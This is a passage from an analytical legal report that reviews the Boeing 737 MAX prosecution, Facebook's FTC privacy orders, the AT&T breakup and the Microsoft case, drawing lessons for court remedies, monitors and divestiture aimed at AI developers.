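O'Connor set a trial for June 2025. On 29 May prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked him to dismiss the charge. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) called such an agreement "as good as it gets for a corporate target", short of prosecutors declining to bring a case.

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
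| Conviction | None if Boeing complied | Guilty plea to the fraud charge | None if Boeing complies |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Money for families | $500 million | Court to decide | A further $444.5 million |
| Who checks compliance | Boeing | Independent monitor | Boeing, with a consultant |
| Length | 3 years | 3 years | 2 years from the consultant's hiring |

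Boeing proposes the consultant, and prosecutors can reject the candidate only for lack of relevant experience or independence. HSBC also nominated its own monitor, but he evaluated the bank's controls himself. Boeing's consultant helps the company review its own programme, watches the company test it and makes recommendations. Boeing has the final say on each recommendation but must explain any refusal to prosecutors. The consultant must also report likely crimes directly to prosecutors. The consultant's reports are confidential.

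The agreement also bars the consultant from reviewing the substance of Boeing's design, engineering or manufacturing decisions, because those are the FAA's responsibility. Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* reads this as a division of labour in which the consultant watches ethics and fraud controls and FAA inspectors watch technical safety. The missing bolts were a failure of both manufacturing and record-keeping, so a consultant could examine the rules on records without checking whether workers had reinstalled the panel correctly.

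Prosecutors argued that the deal secured money and reforms immediately, while a trial might end in acquittal. A jury had already acquitted the MAX's former chief technical pilot, and Boeing might dispute the breach. They also said that Boeing had made real progress on compliance and that the FAA had promised to continue its closer oversight. Some families supported the deal.

Other families argued that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction and escaping independent monitoring. They also objected that prosecutors had signed the agreement before O'Connor ruled on the dismissal. Prosecutors had promised in the agreement not to prosecute even if he refused to dismiss the charge, so a refusal would not have led to a trial. The families asked him to appoint a special prosecutor instead.

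### Why the judge let the case go

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he agreed with much of what the families had said. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called prosecutors' supposed risk of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and top lawyer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. The pilot's acquittal did not change this, since his main defence was that he was a scapegoat for Boeing's wider failures. Boeing also could not easily dispute the breach, because it had left prosecutors to decide whether one had occurred.

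He was most critical of the consultant. A year earlier, prosecutors had insisted that Boeing could not fix its culture without an independent monitor, but now they trusted it to do so with a consultant it had picked. He concluded that the deal did not provide "the necessary accountability" to keep people who fly safe.

The judge still had to approve the dismissal. Federal prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop a charge, but under Fifth Circuit precedent the judge must presume that they are acting in good faith. A judge can refuse if, for example, a prosecutor has taken a bribe or wants to drop the case out of personal dislike for a victim, but not just because the judge thinks the deal is bad for the public. In 1975, the Fifth Circuit reversed a judge who had refused a dismissal for much the same reason.

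O'Connor could reject the plea deal because it required him to convict and sentence Boeing, whereas the dismissal only required him to let prosecutors drop the case. Prosecutors can therefore avoid most judicial review by choosing a settlement that does not need a judgment. If an AI developer made its safety promises in an agreement like Boeing's, a judge who thought them inadequate could do little. The judge would have more control if the promises were in a consent decree.

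### The families' appeals

In November 2025 some of the families asked the Fifth Circuit to overturn the dismissal and set aside both agreements. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), three judges rejected every part of the request on 31 March. They ruled that:

- The challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had freed prosecutors from it.
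- Prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement and had not misled them. In particular, prosecutors could still bring the charge again if Boeing broke the new agreement.
- The victims' rights law did not allow an appeals court to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest.

Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, complained that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The families then asked the full court to review the decision, arguing it gave corporate defendants a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

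The Fifth Circuit refused on 22 May 2026, and its judgment took effect on 18 June. This is the latest result on the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, which was last updated in July. The 2025 agreement runs until at least May 2027.

A Delaware court also dismissed a shareholder suit that sought to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for the problems behind the panel blowout, as Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reported.

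### What the aviation regulator did

The changes to the planes themselves came mainly from the FAA, which grounded the MAX from March 2019 to November 2020. Before lifting the ban, it made Boeing change MCAS so that the system compared two sensors and no longer overpowered the pilots. It also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid. All of this happened before prosecutors filed the criminal charge.

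After the 2024 blowout, the FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s for inspection, sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories, and capped Boeing's 737 production at 38 a month. Airlines pay much of a plane's price on delivery, so the cap limited Boeing's income until the company satisfied the regulator. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. By mid-2026 Boeing was testing a rate of 47, according to CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*.

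The FAA had also taken away Boeing's authority to issue final airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Government inspectors then had to approve each plane before delivery. The FAA returned some of this work in September 2025 and the rest in July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, as Walsh (2026) reported in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*.

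The criminal case produced much more money than the $3.1 million in fines that the FAA proposed in September 2025 for hundreds of quality violations around the time of the blowout. It also led Boeing to commit to spending on safety and to sign an admission that it may not contradict in other lawsuits. The case may have strengthened Boeing's compliance department, but Boeing had appointed its first global compliance chief in May 2020, before the first agreement. Even the Justice Department attributed some of the later improvements to closer FAA oversight.

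The FAA had failed too. Boeing had deceived one of the agency's offices, but the agency had known about the missing removal records for years and had acted on them many times since 2019 without fixing the problem. The accident investigators said weak FAA oversight contributed to the blowout. Mike Whitaker, then the agency's head, told senators in 2024 that the FAA had been too hands-off and had relied too much on checking paperwork.

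### Can a court remedy work without a technical regulator?

The criminal case against Boeing depended on the FAA at every stage. Boeing was charged with deceiving the FAA, and the breach concerned records behind the company's certifications to the agency. Prosecutors then cited the FAA's closer oversight to justify leaving an independent monitor out of the 2025 agreement, so only the FAA was left to check the planes.

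American AI developers have no equivalent regulator. Neither the California nor the New York law lets an agency station inspectors at a developer or hold back a model until it passes a test. The European Commission has stronger powers over models, so a court remedy in the EU would have more technical support.

A fraud charge could still be useful against an AI developer that lied to officials about a dangerous model, but much less so against one that described its weak safeguards honestly. If a settlement copied the limits on Boeing's consultant, perhaps nobody would examine the models.

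Court-ordered tests before a release and a monitor with technical staff could make up for some of this. The judge would then have to settle technical questions that the FAA answers for aircraft, such as which tests are adequate and how much risk is acceptable. Boeing's case cannot show how well such remedies would work, because the company never had an independent monitor.

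## Facebook: a privacy order broken and replaced by a stricter one

Facebook came under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission in 2012 and has had an outside assessor for most of the time since, whereas Boeing reported on itself. In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the order and replaced it with a much stricter one. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then renamed Meta, had broken the new order too.

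### The 2012 order and Cambridge Analytica

In its first complaint, the FTC alleged that Facebook let users limit who could see their information, then shared it with outside app developers anyway. Facebook settled without admitting wrongdoing. When members of the public asked for a fine, the FTC (2012) replied that it had no power to impose one for this kind of first violation, but that Facebook could face penalties if it broke the settlement order.

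The order barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy and required it to get their consent before sharing data more widely than their settings allowed. Facebook also had to run a comprehensive privacy programme and hire an independent professional to assess the programme every two years for 20 years. The order left the method largely to the assessor, who had to use "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession", as quoted by Mondaq. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers.

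In 2014 a researcher used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and about their friends, who had never installed it. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that the transfer affected up to 87 million people.

Facebook's platform let apps collect data about a user's friends, so the researcher could get the data without hacking anything. Passing it on broke Facebook's rules for developers, but by then the data was outside Facebook's systems. An assessor who checked whether Facebook's privacy controls worked as the company described them could therefore find nothing wrong. PricewaterhouseCoopers found the controls effective in its report for February 2015 to February 2017, although Facebook had learned of the transfer in December 2015.

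The FTC's 2019 complaint described failures that a review of written policies could easily miss. Facebook's settings misled users about how to keep their data from their friends' apps. The company also punished developers less severely for breaking its rules if they brought in a lot of revenue.

In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica breach, after a jury found that the company had deceived users about privacy and content, according to Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach* (2026). The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026) reported that this is the largest penalty Meta has received over the breach.

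### The 2019 settlement

The settlement that the FTC (2019) announced on 24 July 2019 included a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of Facebook's revenue the year before. Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC then issued the new order, which lasts 20 years.

The order required Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and to report any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. It also changed who oversaw privacy. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controlled a majority of shareholder votes and could normally replace any director, so the FTC tried to make the people checking on him independent of him.

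| Role | Who appoints them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the board's privacy committee | A nominating committee of independent directors | For their good-faith work on the committee, only a two-thirds vote of shareholders |
| Privacy compliance officers | Facebook, with the privacy committee's approval | The privacy committee only |
| Outside assessor | Facebook, with the FTC's approval | The FTC, or the privacy committee with the FTC's approval |

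The two-thirds rule mattered because Zuckerberg held less than two-thirds of the votes. No manager could sit on the committee, and it had to meet the assessor both with and without management present.

The assessor still reported every two years but now had to do more of the checking itself. According to the FTC (2019), its assessments had to rest on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and could not rely mainly on what management said.

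Zuckerberg and the compliance officers also had to certify separately every quarter that Facebook was following the privacy programme, and every year that it was complying with the whole order. Anyone who certified falsely could face personal civil and criminal penalties.

### The dissents and the majority's reply

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, argued that the violations came directly from Facebook's business of using personal data to target advertising. Facebook profiled and targeted people much as Cambridge Analytica had, but on a larger scale. The settlement did not change that business and let Facebook decide how much privacy was appropriate.

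Chopra also objected that the settlement gave executives immunity and "ratifies Facebook's governance structure instead of changing it", as the Open Markets Institute's *After the FTC Fails to Fix Facebook, Commissioner Chopra's Powerful Dissent* quoted him. Rebecca Slaughter, the other dissenter, wanted the FTC to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg. Even she called the order "exceptional", according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2019).

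The three commissioners in the majority answered in a joint statement (FTC, 2019) that Zuckerberg's personal certifications and the committee's protection from him were real limits on his control. They also argued that a court was unlikely to order as much after a trial.

The majority was probably right about what a court would have done. The violation was deception about privacy, and a judge who had to fit the remedy to it would have had trouble justifying a ban on targeted advertising. But Chopra had identified a real weakness in the order, which added people to check Facebook's decisions without changing its financial reasons for collecting data. An AI developer under a similar order would still earn more by releasing models sooner, and its safety committee would have to resist that pressure for 20 years.

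### The first assessment and the 2023 allegations

Facebook chose the consulting firm Protiviti as its assessor, and the government approved. Protiviti's first report, covering the six months to April 2021, found that the foundations of an effective programme were in place but that "substantial additional work is required". Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) presented the report as the first step in a long process and stressed how well the company had cooperated.

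The public could not judge how serious the gaps were, because the version of the 230-page report that MLex obtained through a records request was heavily redacted. Meta said the FTC had decided what to redact, with input from Meta and the assessor, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*.

On 3 May 2023 the FTC voted 3–0 to begin changing the order. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* made three allegations:

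- Meta had failed to set up an effective privacy programme. The main evidence was Protiviti's report.
- From April 2018 to June 2020, some apps kept receiving private data about people who had not used them for 90 days, although Facebook had promised to cut them off.
- Between 2018 and July 2019, coding errors let children using Messenger Kids join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved.

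The FTC proposed to bar Meta from profiting from data about anyone under 18, including by using it to improve its algorithms. It also proposed to stop Meta from launching any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps.

Meta called this a "political stunt" in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) and denied breaking the agreement. It objected that the FTC was relying on old events and on an assessment that covered only the first six months, when the assessor was due to report again soon.

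Meta had a point about the dates. The Messenger Kids errors ended before the new order existed, and the app error overlapped with it by only about two months. The case that Meta had broken the new order therefore depended mostly on Protiviti's report, which was almost two years old. But the order required Meta to have the programme running by October 2020, so serious gaps after that date could violate it even if Meta later fixed them.

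The proposed ban on launches would have given the assessor much more power, because Meta could no longer have treated the findings as advice. But the standard was very demanding, since a company with thousands of features may always have some material gap, and a gap in employee training could hold up an unrelated product. A similar order for an AI developer would work better if it named the tests that each new model had to pass.

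### The fight over who can change the order

The FTC invoked its statutory power to modify its own orders when the public interest requires it. It could instead have asked the Justice Department to sue for more penalties, as it had in 2019. Burstein, Hutnik and Villafranco (2023) wrote in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data* that the FTC was using this route to significantly expand the order's scope and duration and to cover new conduct. Meta responded in two ways, and the FTC has still not changed the order.

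Meta first asked Judge Kelly to stop the FTC from changing the settlement, arguing that only his court could do so. The settlement consisted of a five-page court order with the FTC's much longer order attached. Kelly ruled in November 2023 that the FTC's order was not part of his own, so he had no jurisdiction over changes to it.

The appeals court in Washington reversed Judge Kelly on 16 May 2025. Judge Randolph (2025), in *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, found the documents unclear on whether the attachment was part of the court's order, but noted that Kelly's 2020 opinion had treated it as such. Kelly therefore had jurisdiction over both the order and the attachment and had to consider Meta's arguments.

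Meta's other response was a separate suit, filed in November 2023, claiming that the FTC's procedure was unconstitutional. It argued, among other things, that:

- the FTC was acting as both accuser and judge
- Meta had a right to a jury
- the law unconstitutionally protected the commissioners from removal by the president.

In March 2024, a trial judge refused to halt the FTC's case. The D.C. Circuit (2024) also refused, finding that none of Meta's claims was likely to succeed under existing precedent. The trial judge paused Meta's suit in June 2025 while other courts considered the FTC's structure (Foretek, 2025, *Meta Gets Court To Pause Its Challenge To FTC Privacy Order*).

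In January 2025, the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* held that the agency could modify an order a company had agreed to, even if the company objected. The commissioners did not decide whether the facts justified any change.

The government has kept defending the FTC's power under the new administration. In April 2026 it asked Kelly to reject Meta's renewed motion, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that Meta's lawyer told Kelly at a November hearing that his court had exclusive jurisdiction. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, more than three and a half years after the FTC made its allegations.

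Much of this delay came from a drafting problem that a sentence or two could have prevented. An order against an AI developer should state whether its terms belong to the court or the regulator, and who can change them. The developer's methods will probably change many times while a long order is in force, so someone will need to update it.

Randolph's opinion also bears on how a judge could hold a developer to its own safety framework. The federal rule against injunctions that refer to another document might not apply if the judge attached the framework to the injunction. The Ninth Circuit has accepted attachments, but the Seventh Circuit has not.

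### What certifications and assessments missed

The app error shows how a company can announce a sensible policy and still break it. If a person no longer used an app, Facebook's software blocked the app from requesting their data directly. But the app could request the data through the account of a friend who still used it, because the software did not check for this.

An assessor who read the policy would have found the 90-day limit, and one who tested the software with a single inactive account might have seen the block working. To find the error, the assessor had to read the code or think to test a second account belonging to a friend. A Facebook engineer noticed the error on 16 June 2020, according to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, and the company told the FTC within two weeks.

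The Messenger Kids errors were similar. On Android phones, when a child started a group chat, the app did not check whether the other members had approval to talk to each other.

These errors are a good reason to give an assessor access to systems as well as documents, but nobody can test every combination. One witness in the FTC's investigation explained that confirming a feature had never used certain data meant checking many rarely used systems. AI developers have the same problem. A safeguard may work in the main chat app but be missing when a customer reaches the model through another route, and a signed test report would not reveal this unless someone had tested both routes.

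Protiviti's report was still much more useful than the earlier assessments. Protiviti identified weaknesses within the programme's first six months and reported them to the government, and its report became the main basis for the 2023 case. The stronger rules on independence and testing may have helped, although Protiviti was also examining a new programme, where gaps were easier to find.

Zuckerberg's certifications are harder to evaluate. A chief executive can't inspect the code of a company that size, so the certification mostly shows that staff told him the company was complying. If they were wrong, he could sign a false statement in good faith, and prosecutors would generally have to prove he knew it was false to convict him. In the public version of its 2023 allegations, the FTC does not accuse him of certifying falsely.

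The threat of personal liability may still have made him ask harder questions before signing. It would be most useful against an AI executive who already knew about a problem, such as a failed safety test or an unreported incident, because the executive would have to disclose it or risk prosecution for lying. An order could make that knowledge easier to prove by requiring staff to report all failed tests and unresolved objections to the executive before each certification.

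## AT&T: a breakup that was carried out

A federal judge was still supervising the parts of the telephone company AT&T twelve years after its 1984 breakup. The breakup is the best-known American test of the idea that divestiture avoids long supervision, such as the 20 years of monitoring that the FTC's 2019 order requires for Facebook.

### The suits of 1949 and 1974

By the 1970s AT&T was the largest company in the world. It wholly owned 22 local telephone companies, which provided 80% of the country's telephones. It also owned a long-distance division, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research arm Bell Laboratories.

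The government first sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest of AT&T. AT&T asked the Defense Department for help, and the Defense Secretary wrote to the Attorney General that the separation would disrupt critical defence projects. AT&T had drafted the letter, according to Judge Harold Greene's August 1982 opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*. The case ended in 1956 with a conduct remedy. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its patents and stay out of every business except regulated communications. The lack of structural change was one reason the Justice Department sued again eighteen years later, according to *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, a history published by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency.

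In its 1974 suit, the Justice Department accused AT&T of using its local monopoly to damage competitors in other markets. Long-distance carriers such as MCI could reach their customers only through AT&T's local lines. The department alleged that AT&T refused some of these connections and made others worse or more expensive, according to Gilroy (1984), in *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture*, a report for Congress. AT&T had also barred customers from attaching other companies' telephones to its network. When regulators ended that rule in 1968, AT&T insisted on a protective device that only it supplied. The department also alleged that AT&T used monopoly profits to undercut its competitors and steered its local companies towards buying from Western Electric.

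Legal disputes stopped the exchange of evidence for more than 30 months, and the trial did not begin until January 1981. The government called close to 100 witnesses and AT&T about 250.

### Why AT&T agreed

In September 1981, partway through AT&T's defence, Greene refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the government's evidence showed violations "in a number of ways over a lengthy period of time", and that AT&T now had to refute it. AT&T's executives began to think seriously about settling.

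AT&T's leaders most wanted to keep Western Electric and Bell Labs, which they saw as the company's future. The local companies were less profitable and relied on subsidies from long-distance calls. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, objected to those links between local service and the rest of AT&T, and he pursued the case even though the Defense and Commerce Departments wanted it dropped. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up the local companies, and in return the government agreed to lift the 1956 limits that had kept AT&T out of the computer business. Most newspapers reported the deal as a victory for AT&T. The case shows that a court can carry out a very large breakup, but not that it can force one on a company that is still fighting.

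The two sides also tried to avoid a full review. They presented the settlement to a New Jersey court as a change to the 1956 decree and told Greene that they were just dismissing his case. Greene called this reasoning "disingenuous". He took over the New Jersey case and applied the Tunney Act, which requires public comment on an antitrust settlement and a judge's finding that it is in the public interest.

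Greene received more than 600 comments on the settlement. He could not rewrite it, but he said he would reject it unless the parties made ten changes, and they agreed within two weeks. AT&T had a strong reason to accept his terms because it needed a court's approval to escape the 1956 decree. Judge O'Connor had much less success when he rejected Boeing's plea deal, because prosecutors could respond by dropping the charge.

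### Dividing the company

AT&T wrote the plan for its own breakup and filed it in December 1982. Greene required six more changes and approved the plan in August 1983. AT&T carried it out on 1 January 1984.

The breakup was much easier because AT&T's local companies were already separate corporations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* of 1974 listed each one as a corporation serving particular states. Under the plan, they kept their names and territories, and AT&T grouped them under seven new regional holding companies, each with its own board, officers and employees. The seven received about $115.5 billion of AT&T's $149.5 billion in assets, or 77%, according to Gilroy.

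| What AT&T had to divide | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Local networks, mobile service and Yellow Pages directories | Regional companies |
| Long-distance service, including within states | AT&T |
| Telephones that customers already rented | AT&T, though the regional companies could sell new ones |
| Equipment and buildings that both sides used | The local company, if it was the main user |
| Almost one million employees | 60–70% to the regional companies |
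| Patents | AT&T kept them, but the regional companies could use existing ones, and any issued in the next five years, without paying royalties |
| Western Electric and Bell Labs | AT&T |
| The Bell name | Regional companies, except for Bell Labs and AT&T's foreign businesses |

The regional companies lost Bell Labs as their research arm, so they set up a joint one, Bell Communications Research. It had a budget of $878 million for 1984 and expected to employ about 8,000 people by the end of the year. AT&T also had to give the local companies priority for research, manufacturing and other support until September 1987.

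AT&T's local companies had also carried long-distance calls within their states, so separating local from long-distance service required new boundaries. The plan divided AT&T's territory into 161 areas. A regional company could carry calls within an area, but AT&T or a competitor had to carry calls between areas. The local networks also needed new equipment, at an expected cost of $2.5 billion, before AT&T's competitors could connect on equal terms. Under the decree, the companies had until September 1986 to finish most of this work.

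### Twelve years of supervision

The regional companies still had local monopolies after the split. If one of them started its own long-distance service, it would have the same reason to obstruct MCI that AT&T once had. The decree therefore barred them from long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and information services. These line-of-business limits were the main reason Greene stayed involved.

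The original settlement had also barred the regional companies from selling telephones and publishing the Yellow Pages, but Greene insisted on allowing both. He also let a company enter other barred businesses if it proved to the court that there was "no substantial possibility" that it could use its local monopoly to impede competition there. This made the decree more flexible, but it required a judge to predict how competition would develop in markets that were changing quickly.

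Some of the disputes were detailed. Before the split, Greene had to decide in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1983) whether one regional company, Bell Atlantic, could sell customer equipment early. In 1985 he considered whether AT&T should temporarily share a database system so that other carriers could offer an advanced service. In 1987 he faced several motions to remove line-of-business limits, which together covered all of them. In March 1988 he gave the companies more freedom to transmit information services but kept strict controls elsewhere because he believed they were still behaving anticompetitively, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regional Phone Firm Curbs Must Remain, Greene Says*. One of the seven companies, NYNEX, was also charged with criminal contempt for allegedly breaking one of the limits. There were also numerous appeals.

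Congress replaced the decree in February 1996 with a law that let the regional companies offer long-distance service once they had opened their local markets to competition. The law moved many of the questions to a regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. In April Greene formally ended the decree, effective from February.

The court still had oversight work after the breakup, but the breakup changed what Greene had to oversee. Under a conduct remedy alone, he would have had to check whether AT&T's local companies favoured AT&T's long-distance service over MCI's. After the split, they had much less reason to do so, and much of his work was keeping them out of businesses that would bring back the conflict of interest. Hammer's 2026 essay *Behavioral Antitrust Realism* calls the decree a hybrid aimed more at policing behaviour than at physically dismantling AT&T. "Hybrid" is fair, but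 the claim that the decree was aimed more at behaviour is hard to reconcile with its moving 77% of the company's assets.

The results for customers were mixed. Local rates rose as the old subsidies ended, and customers were less satisfied with their service, according to the Federal Judicial Center. The regional companies did well, partly because they charged long-distance carriers high prices for connections. The market eventually became more competitive, although new technology and the 1996 law make it hard to say how much of this came from the breakup.

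The separation did not last. The regional companies began to merge in the 1990s, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T itself for $16 billion and took its name. Bell Atlantic merged with NYNEX, became Verizon and bought MCI. A court that wants the parts of a company to stay separate may have to forbid them to recombine, and someone would also have to enforce that ban.

### The FTC's study of forced sales

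AT&T is only one case, and few American breakups have been nearly as large. Mergers provide more evidence. When two competitors want to merge, the FTC often allows it on the condition that they sell part of the combined business to another company. In 2017 the agency published a study of how well these sales had worked.

The study covered 89 orders from 2006 to 2012, affecting 400 markets, with 79 divestitures and 121 buyers, according to the FTC staff's summary. In its case studies, the FTC counted an order as successful only if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it, so it was not enough for the buyer to stay in business.

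The FTC (2017) reported that every sale of an ongoing business succeeded, as did most sales of selected assets, such as a few products or facilities. The law firm Hughes Hubbard noted in *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* that around 20% of the orders in the case studies had failed. Since none of the failures were sales of ongoing businesses, the failure rate for selected assets was presumably higher.

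A likely explanation is that an ongoing business comes with its own managers, suppliers, customers and computer systems. Someone who buys only selected assets has to provide whatever is missing, often while competing against the company that sold them.

The FTC was evaluating its own work, and the study period was favorable because it ended before two orders in which the buyer went bankrupt within a year. One came from the car-rental company Hertz's purchase of a competitor, and the other involved the supermarket chain Haggen.

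The results may also overstate how well a breakup would work for a company that has always operated as one. Merging companies have usually been separate until recently, so it is easier to see where to divide them. They also have a good reason to cooperate, because they want their deal approved. A company that has lost a long trial may have little reason to help a future competitor succeed.

### Haggen: a buyer that was too small

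In January 2015, the FTC allowed the supermarket chain Albertsons to buy its competitor Safeway for $9.2 billion. The agency required the two companies to sell 168 stores to preserve competition in 130 local markets (*Agency's Largest Supermarket Divestiture Order to Date Requires Sales to Four Buyers*, 2015). Haggen bought 146 of them.

Haggen had only 18 stores, all in Washington and Oregon. Buying 146 more brought its total to 164 and took it into California, Nevada and Arizona. Its staff would grow from 2,000 to more than 10,000, according to Chain Store Age's *Albertson's and Safeway to sell 146 stores to Haggen* (2014). Turcsik reported in *Haggen to convert 146 stores in five months* that Haggen took over the first store on 12 February and planned to convert all 146 within five months.

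The plan failed almost immediately. In June Haggen complained that Albertsons had not provided the training and technology it had promised. In July Albertsons sued Haggen for $40 million over unpaid inventory, and Haggen began laying off hundreds of workers. It announced in August that it would sell 27 stores. In September it filed for bankruptcy and sued Albertsons for $1 billion, alleging that Albertsons had sabotaged the handover. These dates come from the Bellingham Business Journal's *Timeline of Haggen's downfall*.

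By November Haggen was seeking permission to sell even its successful stores in the Northwest. In March 2016 a bankruptcy court let Albertsons buy 29 of the remaining stores for $106 million and so take over the company that the FTC had relied on to compete with it.

Albertsons settled Haggen's suit for $5.75 million in cash and an $8.25 million claim in the bankruptcy, so no court ruled on the alleged sabotage. But the plan would have been very risky even with Albertsons' full cooperation. Haggen was trying to become nine times larger in five months, mostly in places where it had no experience, and it needed help from the competitor it was supposed to challenge.

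Haggen's purchase also shows that an ongoing business can be hard to distinguish from a set of selected assets. The stores were open, with staff and customers, but Haggen did not get a complete supermarket chain. It had to rebrand the stores and run them with managers who had previously handled 18. Selling to several established chains might have been safer, if enough of them were interested.

The FTC also remained involved after the sale. As Haggen closed stores, the agency had to approve a change to the contract terms that limited Albertsons' ability to rehire the workers it had transferred.

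### When a divestiture can work

A breakup makes the most sense when the harm comes from having the parts under one owner. AT&T could profit from giving MCI a bad connection because it owned both the local lines and a competing long-distance service. Separating them removed much of that incentive. If AT&T had instead been hiding dangerous faults in its equipment, each of the eight companies resulting from the breakup could still have done so. The same would be true of an AI developer that concealed safety incidents.

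The parts must also be able to work separately. Courts should be sceptical when a company says they can't, because it has an interest in saying so. In 1981 AT&T submitted a Defense Department paper warning that a breakup would endanger military communications. The settlement addressed this concern by requiring the local companies to set up a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

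AT&T's local companies could work separately because each had its own territory, network and customers. Research was harder to divide by territory, and the settlement left Bell Labs whole. Patents were easier to share than a laboratory and its researchers, because two companies can use the same invention at once.

Finally, a divested business needs capable management. AT&T avoided Haggen's problem by distributing the local companies to its shareholders instead of selling them. Shareholders received one share in each regional company for every ten AT&T shares they owned, and the existing businesses carried on under new holding companies. Each of the seven regional companies started with at least $15 billion in assets and more than 74,000 employees.

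A spin-off like this does little to change control if one person holds most of the votes. If Meta, for example, split itself the same way and kept the same voting rights, Mark Zuckerberg would control both halves. To get independent owners, a court would have to order him to give up his shares in one half or require its sale to someone else, and would then need to find a stronger buyer than Haggen.

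## Microsoft and Google: breakups reversed or refused, and technical committees

In June 2000 a federal judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. To prevent a founder from controlling both companies, the order would have barred Bill Gates, and any other current or former insider with more than 5% of the shares, from keeping stock in both. An appeals court reversed the order a year later, before the split took place, and two other judges have since refused to break up Google. In all three cases the company ended up with a list of rules and a technical committee, a small group of experts who check its products, code or data.

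### The order to split Microsoft

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers, so most developers wrote their programs for it. Netscape's web browser threatened that advantage because programs written for the browser could, in principle, run on any operating system. Microsoft made its own browser, Internet Explorer, hard to remove from Windows and pressed computer makers and internet providers not to promote Netscape's.

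Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson held Microsoft liable in April 2000. On 7 June he ordered it to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software, including Office and Internet Explorer, and barred them from recombining while the judgment lasted.

Judge Jackson ordered Microsoft's breakup partly because he did not trust the company to follow rules. In an earlier case, in December 1997, he had ordered it to offer computer makers a version of Windows 95 without Internet Explorer. Microsoft offered them one version that was out of date and another that would not start. Jackson described this compliance as illusory and the company as "untrustworthy".

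He adopted the government's plan with few changes and took no evidence on whether it would work. He then suspended the order while Microsoft appealed.

### Why the appeals court reversed it

In June 2001 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, unanimously upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. It still threw out the breakup, for three reasons:

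- Jackson had held no hearing on the remedy, although the two sides disagreed about the facts and Microsoft had offered witnesses.
- He had not adequately explained how the breakup would achieve the aims of antitrust law.
- The appeals court had rejected some of his findings of liability, so a remedy designed for all of them might no longer fit.

The court also took Jackson off the case because he had given secret interviews to reporters while it was in progress.

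A new judge could have fixed these mistakes and ordered the same breakup, but the appeals court gave two reasons to hesitate. Courts had mostly broken up companies that had grown by buying others, and Microsoft had grown largely as a single company. It had no existing divisions like AT&T's separate local telephone companies. The court also wanted stronger evidence that Microsoft's illegal conduct had preserved its monopoly. Jackson himself had found too little evidence that Netscape would already have brought real competition to operating systems if Microsoft had left it alone.

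The Justice Department, under a new administration, stopped seeking a breakup of Microsoft in September 2001, so no court decided whether the evidence was strong enough to justify one.

### The special master removed in 1998

Jackson had also tried to get expert help in the earlier case over a 1995 consent decree. In December 1997 he appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, as a special master, an outsider who performs some of a judge's work. Lessig was to hear evidence and propose findings on whether Microsoft had broken the decree by tying its browser to Windows.

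Microsoft objected, and the D.C. Circuit removed Lessig in June 1998. The court held that a difficult technical subject and a crowded schedule did not justify having a non-judge decide the main dispute, at least without both sides' consent. Courts could still use masters for narrower jobs, such as working out the details of a remedy.

An AI developer could rely on this ruling to object if a judge asked an outside expert to decide whether its safety tests had met its legal obligations. Appointing an expert only to gather evidence and give advice would be much easier to defend on appeal.

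### The 2002 judgment and its committee

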